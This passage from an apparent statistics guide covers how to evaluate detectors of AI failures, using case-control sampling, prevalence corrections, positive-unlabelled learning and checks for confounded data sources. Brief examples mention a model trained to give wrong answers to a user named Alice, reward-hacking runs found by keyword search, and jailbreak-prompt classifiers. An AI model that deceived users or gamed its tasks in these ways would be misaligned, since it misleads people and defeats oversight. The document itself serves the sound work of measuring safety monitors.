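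For some kinds of failure, even a planted example is hard to label with certainty. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may have learned a reflex without intending to make Alice believe something false, so it might be a poor test for a detector of strategic deception. They find the same ambiguity in models told to play a deceptive character, and expect natural cases to be at least as hard to label. The problem is smaller for failures defined by an action, such as sending private data outside the company.

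### Sampling by outcome

Sometimes a developer's records contain both outcomes, but one is rare and the predictor is expensive to run. The developer can then use a case-control design, which includes all the failures and a random sample of the safe cases.

If the developer keeps every failure and 1 in 99 safe cases, the odds of failure in the sample are 99 times the true odds, for both flagged and unflagged cases. On the log-odds scale, this adds log(99) to the intercept and leaves the slope unchanged. According to *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), logistic regression is the only model of its type with this property.

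Recovering true probabilities requires correcting the intercept. If π is the true prevalence and s the share of failures in the sample, King and Zeng give

corrected intercept = estimated intercept − log[((1 − π)/π) × (s/(1 − s))]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 recorded runs failed, and the developer runs the predictor on those 100 and a random 100 of the 9,900 safe runs. It flags 80 of the failures and 5 of the safe runs:

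| | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −1.56 | −6.15 |
| Slope | 4.33 | 4.33 |
| Failure probability, flagged | 94.1% | 13.9% |
| Failure probability, unflagged | 17.4% | 0.2% |

The correction is log(99), or 4.60. Without it, the developer would expect 94% of flagged runs to fail.

King and Zeng recommend starting with equal numbers of both outcomes, and rarely collecting more than two to five times as many cases of the common outcome as of the rare one. In this example, the standard error of the slope is 0.52 with 100 safe runs. If the flag rates stay the same, it would be 0.32 with 500 safe runs and 0.25 with all 9,900.

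To use this method, the developer must know the outcomes and the true prevalence, and must select randomly within each outcome. The failures and safe cases must also come from the same population. King and Zeng give the example of mistakenly comparing liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The patients also differ in having sought medical care and received the right tests. Comparing jailbreak attempts that an attacker reported with ordinary customer requests would be a similar mistake.

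The regression also has to have the right form. If it might not, weighting each failure by π/s and each safe case by (1 − π)/(1 − s) can give better results in large samples. Here the weights would be 0.02 and 1.98. With these weights, the usual standard errors are badly wrong, so the analysis needs robust ones.

### What unlabelled cases can add

A developer with only known failures may also have a large pool of cases that nobody has labelled. Combining the two is called positive-unlabelled learning. The pool is a mixture of failures and safe cases, so the share of the pool that the predictor flags, g, is

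g = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false positive rate

If the known failures are a random draw from all failures, they provide the sensitivity, and the equation can be solved for the false positive rate:

false positive rate = (g − π × sensitivity) / (1 − π)

In the all-failure set, sensitivity is 80%. Suppose the predictor flags 12% of 10,000 unlabelled prompts from the same source:

| Prevalence in the pool | False positive rate | Odds ratio |
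|---|---|---|
| Near 0% | 12.0% | 29 |
| 1% | 11.3% | 31 |
| 5% | 8.4% | 43 |
| 10% | 4.4% | 86 |
| 15% | 0% | infinite |

Ignoring sampling error, the odds ratio is at least 29 at any prevalence of failure. The predictor flags 80% of failures. If it flagged safe prompts equally often, it would also flag 80% of the pool, but it flags a smaller share. The unlabelled prompts therefore show the direction of the slope.

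The calculation is valid only if the known failures are a random draw from all failures. METR found many of its natural examples by searching for words such as "cheat" and "hack", so those runs are probably easier to detect than the failures nobody found. Suppose prevalence is 10% and the predictor flags 80% of known failures but only 40% of all failures. The calculation then gives an odds ratio of 86, when the true value is 6.8. The best check is to label a random sample of the pool, and any failures in that sample also give a direct estimate of sensitivity.

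Unlabelled cases are much less helpful to someone whose labelled cases are all safe. Solving the equation for sensitivity means dividing by the prevalence, so at a prevalence of 1%, an error of one percentage point in g becomes an error of 100 percentage points in sensitivity.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, found a similar limit in practice. Kadadekar scored each response by how similar its embedding (a list of numbers representing the text) was to the average embedding of known safe responses. On two data sets with human labels, this score had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.55, because safe examples alone don't show the direction in which unsafe responses differ. Subtracting the average embedding of an unlabelled pool raised the AUROC to between 0.58 and 0.67 when just over half the pool was unsafe. When only 5% of the pool was unsafe, the AUROC was between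 0.48 and 0.53. Using labelled unsafe responses, 105 for one data set and 634 for the other, gave an AUROC between 0.57 and 0.69.

### Easy contrasts and different sources

When a contrast is manufactured, the new cases are often easier to classify than real ones, and failures and safe cases often come from different sources. Medical research suggests that such differences can distort results substantially. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that case-control studies tend to compare the sickest patients with the healthiest controls. It cites a review of 184 studies in which such designs overestimated a test's performance threefold compared with studies that recruited everyone together.

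*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) shows how data sources affect predictors of malicious prompts. The study combined 18 data sets and merged two of them for testing, which left 17. Six of these contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier could label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognizing the data set. In ordinary cross-validation, a classifier that used a model's activations had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left each data set out of the training data in turn, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Single-class data sets explain only part of the drop, since a gap of 12.5 percentage points in accuracy between the two methods remained on five data sets that had both kinds of prompt.

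Leaving out whole sources is a useful check, but it doesn't remove the confounding from the test. If the omitted source contains only failures, those failures can be compared only with safe cases from other sources.

A second check is to test how well irrelevant features predict the outcome. *Judging by the Cover* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.973 from six surface features of the text on HaluEval QA, a set of correct and invented answers in which the invented ones are much longer. An AUROC of 0.97 on this data therefore would not show that a predictor uses anything beyond those features. For a safety predictor, a similar baseline could use the length of the text, its formatting and the name of the source.

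Matching removes some of these differences. Kadadekar trained a classifier to predict the labels of responses from the prompts alone. Its AUROC was 0.68 to 0.83 on the two full data sets, but fell to between 0.50 and 0.55 when the comparison used only prompts that had both safe and unsafe responses. Within-task AUROC is the same kind of comparison for predictors that read responses or agent runs.

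None of these checks shows that manufactured failures are as hard to predict as natural ones. To test that, the tester needs at least a few natural failures that were not used to train the predictor or set its threshold. Suppose a predictor flags 95% of manufactured failures but only 6 of 12 natural ones. The exact 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to natural failures is 21% to 79%, which is wide but excludes the 95% sensitivity measured on manufactured failures.
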